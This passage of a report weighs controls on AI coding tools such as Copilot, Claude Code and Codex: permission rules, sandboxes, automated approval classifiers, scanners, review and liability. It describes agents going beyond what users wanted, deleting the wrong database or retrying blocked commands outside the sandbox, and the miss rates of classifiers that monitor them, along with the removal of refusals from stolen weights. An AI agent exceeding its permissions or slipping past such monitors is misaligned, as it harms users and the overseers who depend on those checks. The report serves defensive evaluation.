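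The limit is especially important for inline completion, because small models can handle it and running them locally avoids sending requests to a server. Many of the models suited to it are base models, and the base models in Zhang and colleagues' tests completed nearly every harmful task. A developer can publish an aligned model instead, but users can weaken its refusals with further training, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

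A company that never publishes its model weights can still have them stolen. A thief could run the model without the company's filters or account checks and try to train away its refusals. Protecting the weights therefore also protects the company's other safeguards, so Anthropic's six-week delay has some bearing on misuse, even though it is separate from the pause on releases.

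## Controls in the editor, the repository and the build process

Organisations that use AI coding tools can set their own controls, many of which work regardless of which model wrote the code. For example, an online shop might ask a coding agent to add a page where customers upload invoices. The agent could delete the wrong database while doing this, or it could write a page that works but lets an attacker overwrite files on the server. Permissions and sandboxes can limit the damage an agent does while it works, and scanning, review and testing can catch flaws in the code it writes. None of these measures does much to stop a person who wants harmful software and controls the machine.

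### Choosing the tools and their settings

A company can decide which tools its developers may use before anyone writes code. GitHub lets the owner of a company's enterprise account choose which repositories can use Copilot's cloud agent and which outside tools the agent can reach. Managers lower in the company can then tighten these limits.

Claude Code and Codex often run on a developer's own machine, where the developer could change the settings. Both therefore support rules that only an administrator can change. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, these rules can limit Codex's permissions, web searches and connections to outside tools. But if Codex can't download the rules from OpenAI's service and has no valid saved copy, it runs without them. A company can avoid depending on the download by installing the rules on each machine.

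A setting may also cover one kind of tool but not another. Copilot customers can exclude sensitive files from prompts, but jorgebalderas warned that this works only in the editor, not in agent mode or the command-line tool, and advised keeping sensitive data out of the agent's reach altogether.

### Asking for secure code

The shop can add standing security instructions to every prompt. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* tested this by having Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. The paragraph listed specific protections, such as strong password hashing and checks on all user input. With it, scanners reported about 35% fewer problems per application, and it worked equally well in both agents.

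The result in *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) was much less encouraging. In a test of five older models on 50 tasks, security instructions reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The studies count different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. The 400 web applications averaged about 17 reported problems each. If an instruction removes a third of them, the application is safer but still counts as vulnerable.

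Surrounding code affects agents as well as completion models. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote more secure code when nearby code already contained the right protections, even without an instruction to copy them. Telling agents to follow existing conventions strengthened the influence of both secure and insecure code. A common instruction like "match our style" could therefore make new code less secure in a neglected project, and fixing old code may improve new code too.

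### Approving what an agent does

Permission rules can stop an agent from taking an action because the harness applies them before carrying it out, whereas an instruction in a prompt can only influence the agent. In Claude Code, the harness checks first for rules that forbid the action, then for rules that require the user's approval, and finally for rules that allow the action without approval. A narrow permission therefore can't create an exception to a broad ban. But Anthropic warns that a rule against a command is not a security boundary, because the rule may not match when the agent runs the same program in a different form.

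Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't establish that people are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

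An automated classifier called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected six that it allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%). However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have worried less about damage than a developer would. Anthropic also ran the study itself and used it to support making auto mode the default on several plans from August 2026.

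Real mistakes can be harder to recognise than the dangerous commands in that study. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

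The classifier has two stages, which illustrate the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms:

| | Routine actions wrongly blocked | Real excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast first check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With a slower second check of anything flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepts that its checks will miss more problems, because people would switch the checks off if they interrupted too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission prompts, although administrators can prohibit that mode.

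Codex can also use an automated reviewer in place of the developer, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The reviewer examines only actions that would otherwise need approval, such as connecting to a blocked website. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

These reviewers are not meant to find insecure code. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files within the project without a check by the classifier, and Codex's reviewer does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox, so neither would stop the shop's flawed upload page.

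### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits the damage a command can do even if someone has approved it. The operating system can prevent the command from changing files outside the project or connecting to unapproved websites. The defaults differ considerably between tools:

| Tool | Default limit on files | Default limit on the network | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Permission rules but no sandbox | Permission rules but no sandbox | The developer, unless an administrator locks the settings |
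| Codex on a developer's machine | Can change only the project and temporary folders | Off | The developer, unless an administrator forbids it |
| Codex in the cloud | Isolated container | Off once setup is complete | Whoever configures the environment |
| Copilot cloud agent | Temporary environment, with changes saved to one branch | Firewall | Whoever manages the firewall policy |

A branch is a separate line of changes, so the Copilot agent can't alter the main version of the shop's software directly.

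When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's own tools for reading and editing files. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* calls the belief that it restricts everything the most common mistake. Anthropic explains that, by default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if it can't start. The agent may also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Administrators can disable both behaviours, and a company that relies on the sandbox probably should.

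OpenAI applies stricter rules to its own staff's use of Codex. It doesn't allow the full-access mode, and it permits connections to some websites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026).

None of the three companies documents how often these limits prevent damage. Unlike permission prompts, the limits don't depend on a tired developer noticing a bad command. An agent may still damage anything it has permission to change, including the shop's only copy of an unsaved file.

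### Scanning the finished change

When the Copilot cloud agent writes code, GitHub runs three security checks on it. CodeQL, a static analyser, looks for flaws without running the code. A dependency check compares any added packages (ready-made code from other developers) with a database of known vulnerabilities. Secret scanning looks for passwords and access keys. The agent tries to fix what these checks find before it requests a review.

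In June, GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced the same checks for other agents that work in GitHub repositories, including Claude and Codex. The checks are on by default. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) explains that repository administrators can turn off individual checks, for example if CodeQL takes too long.

Inline completion doesn't get this protection automatically. An accepted suggestion becomes part of the developer's own work, so a company has to scan everyone's changes to cover it. GitHub lets companies require scan results before anyone can merge a change, and the rule applies to both people and agents.

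The value of scanning depends on how many flaws the scanner finds. The most useful figures come from *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), in which a reviewer checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one particular weakness. A second reviewer checked a tenth of them and agreed almost perfectly with the first. About 39% of the programs were vulnerable.

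| Scanner | Vulnerable programs found | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Only when both raise an alarm | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs. Semgrep missed nearly half but raised far more false alarms. Calculated from these figures and the overall share of vulnerable programs, the proportion of secure programs wrongly flagged was about 11% for CodeQL and about 32% for Semgrep.

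Running both scanners and acting on either alarm would help less than one might hope. The share found would be

34% + 54% − 30% = 58%

which is only slightly better than Semgrep alone, because the two mostly find the same flaws. The study's overall agreement rates (61% for CodeQL and 65% for Semgrep) don't quite fit its other figures, which imply about 68% and 63%. The conclusion that both scanners miss a lot doesn't depend on which are right.

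CodeQL did much better in another study. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL's results with manual inspection of 40 programs, and the two agreed on 37. The paper reports that CodeQL found 90.5% of the vulnerable programs and that 95% of its alarms were correct. The study used rules chosen for the weaknesses in its test, including 12 written for those particular scenarios, so the test was easier for CodeQL than an ordinary project would be.

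The sample also makes the share found look high, because half of it consisted of programs CodeQL had flagged. If 19 of every 20 flagged programs and 2 of every 20 unflagged ones are vulnerable, the result depends on how many programs CodeQL flags. In a collection of 100 programs where it flags 20,

share found = 19 / (19 + 8) ≈ 70%

This would still be twice as high as in Firouzi and Ghafari's study.

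At the other extreme, Blain and Noiseux report that six common tools together missed 88 of 90 flaws, and that CodeQL missed all 90. They run a company that makes a competing analyser, which had proved the flaws used in the test. Many involved integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. The proof shows that some number would cause the fault, but not that an attacker could supply that number in a real program. The result is good evidence that the usual scanners miss certain kinds of flaw, but 98% shouldn't be read as their general miss rate.

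A scanner's accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the kind of flaw. *PurpCode* also found that CodeQL raised false alarms for the problems it reported most often, and that another analyser was better at finding serious ones. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is secure. False alarms may also lead an agent to make unnecessary edits, since it tries to fix reported problems without waiting for a person to check them.

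### Checking the packages an agent adds

Security instructions can make dependency checks more important. In the experiment with 400 web applications, adding the security paragraph roughly doubled the number of packages the agents declared. The agents often added login and session features to applications that had no users, because the instructions mentioned passwords and access control.

Serious problems in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, but serious warnings about packages rose. The number of warnings per package did not rise, so the agents were choosing more packages rather than worse ones. The serious package warnings all came from JavaScript projects, because the Python scanner gave no severity ratings. A warning also doesn't establish that the application uses the vulnerable part of a package.

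A dependency check helps here, but it finds only vulnerabilities that somebody has already reported. The shop could also tell the agent which packages it may use, or ask it to leave out security features the application doesn't need. Using fewer packages would leave the shop with less to update later.

### Review and testing before release

After the automated checks, a person can review the agent's pull request. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, only people with permission to change the repository can assign the Copilot cloud agent a task, and whoever assigned the task can't approve the resulting pull request. If the project requires approval, someone else has to approve the change. Companies can also require a particular team to approve edits to sensitive files, including the agent's own configuration.

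There seems to be no good measurement of how many flaws human reviewers catch in agents' pull requests. A reviewer has more time than a developer clicking through permission prompts, but may have thousands of lines to read.

Automated review has mixed results. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's reviewer frequently missed serious flaws such as SQL injection and mostly commented on style and typing errors. GitHub may have improved it since. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review flawed programs that the models had written earlier, and they identified 70 of 89 as vulnerable (78.7%). But the test included no secure programs, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%. One model did score 100%, which could reflect either good judgement or excessive suspicion.

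Kabanov's experiment is better evidence that a separate security review can help, because it measured the finished code and found that more of it both worked and was secure. The experiment doesn't show that the same model can replace an independent reviewer. If a model lacks information about a weakness, it may miss that weakness both when writing the code and when reviewing it.

The shop's last chance to find the flaw is to test the upload page before release. Ordinary tests check whether customers can upload invoices, and insecure code often passes them. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The agents produced working solutions in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but solutions that were also secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Even combining the most favourable figures,

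secure share of working solutions ≤ 25.1 / 73.6 ≈ 34%

so at least 66% of each agent's working solutions were insecure. As with SusVibes, the share in ordinary projects should be lower.

The benchmark's security tests attack the running program. Its researchers checked that each test failed on the vulnerable version of the code and passed on the fixed one. A company can add a test checked in the same way whenever it repairs a flaw, so that an agent can't bring the flaw back unnoticed. Such tests cover only expected attacks, though, so they don't replace scanning.

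Testing an agent's code can be risky, because the scripts that build and test software may have access to passwords that the agent doesn't have. By default, GitHub doesn't run these scripts on the cloud agent's pull requests until someone with permission to change the repository approves. Repository administrators can turn this protection off.

### What happens when the developer is the threat

Most of these controls are designed on the assumption that the developer's wishes are legitimate. Claude Code's classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and Codex's reviewer may allow a high-risk action if the user clearly wanted it. This makes sense when the danger is an agent doing more than the user wanted, but it offers little protection against a user who asks for malware.

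Some rules are stricter. For example, Claude Code's auto mode won't approve sending secrets to an outside service. But Anthropic says a user who wants to do this can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. On a personal computer, the user can also switch off the sandbox and keep the code out of any repository where someone would scan it.

A company has more power over an employee because it can lock the settings on work machines and control the shared repository. If a developer used an agent to hide a back door in the shop's software, another reviewer might notice it. The Copilot cloud agent's commits (saved changes) name the person who started the task and link to a record of the session, so investigators could see what that person asked for. With inline completion, the repository would show the developer's commit but probably not which lines the tool suggested.

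Logs can also reveal misuse before release. When something suspicious happens on an employee's machine, OpenAI's security team uses an AI system to examine the Codex logs, which include the original request and the actions that followed. Codex doesn't export these logs by default, and a company that turns on export must choose separately whether to include the text of prompts. Codex logs also wouldn't show malware that an employee wrote with another tool on a personal machine.

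Static analysers are poorly suited to this job because they mainly detect vulnerabilities in a program, not harm the program is meant to do. The table compares the controls and marks an effect "unmeasured" where there seems to be no published figure.

| Control | Misuse by the user | Insecure code | Damaging agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and models | Weak outside company machines; unmeasured | Depends on the model chosen | Can remove risky tools; unmeasured |
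| Security instructions | Little or none | Some improvement, from 4 points fewer vulnerable programs to a third fewer reported problems | Unmeasured |
| Human approval of commands | Little or none | Not designed for it | Caught 13.6% of obvious cases |
| Automated approval of commands | Little, since it follows the user's wishes; unmeasured | Doesn't check ordinary edits | Caught 89% of obvious cases and 83% of 52 real ones |
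| Sandboxes and network limits | Weak if the user can turn them off; unmeasured | Little or none | Should limit the damage; unmeasured |
| Secret scanning | May catch a leaked password; unmeasured | Covers exposed secrets only; unmeasured | Acts too late for most |
| Static analysis | Not designed for it; unmeasured | Found 34% to 54% of vulnerable programs in the largest hand-checked test | Little or none |
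| Dependency checks | Unmeasured | Known flaws in packages only; share found unmeasured | Little or none |
| Automated code review | Unmeasured | Mixed results | Acts after most of the damage |
| Human code review | May catch an insider; unmeasured | Unmeasured for agents' pull requests | Can stop a bad change from reaching customers; unmeasured |
| Tests before release | Little or none | Ordinary tests miss many flaws; security tests cover only expected attacks | Can catch broken software; unmeasured |

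### Who is responsible for the result

GitHub tells users of inline suggestions that they "assume all risks associated with generated code", including security vulnerabilities. In the same document, it describes responsible AI as a "shared commitment" between GitHub and its customers. GitHub also holds users of terminal agents ultimately responsible for the commands they allow.

There are good reasons to give the user much of the responsibility. GitHub can't know whether the shop will put its upload page on the public internet or let only two accountants use it. The shop decides what to release, and it can test the whole application, while the provider may see only a few files. If providers had to pay for every flaw, they might block more legitimate code or demand to inspect much more of their customers' work.

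The argument is weaker when it relies on people approving each suggestion or command. In Anthropic's own study, testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time. A provider that knows this can't reasonably treat every approval as an informed decision. Providers also choose the defaults for millions of people, most of whom will never read about sandbox settings.

Stronger duties for providers could start with what they control. One duty could be to publish how many flaws their checks find and how often those checks raise false alarms, separately for chat, inline completion and agents. Another could be to make a tool stop, or at least show a prominent warning, when its sandbox or its administrator's rules fail to load. Neither would require a provider to guarantee that all the code its tool generates is secure. A business using the tool would still have to keep the checks on, review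 important changes and fix flaws after release.

GitHub's statement also leaves out the people most likely to suffer. If an attacker steals invoices through the upload page, some of the harm falls on the shop's customers, who never agreed to assume the risks of Copilot's code. The problem is worse with misuse, because the user who accepts the risk is the attacker and the victims aren't part of the agreement.
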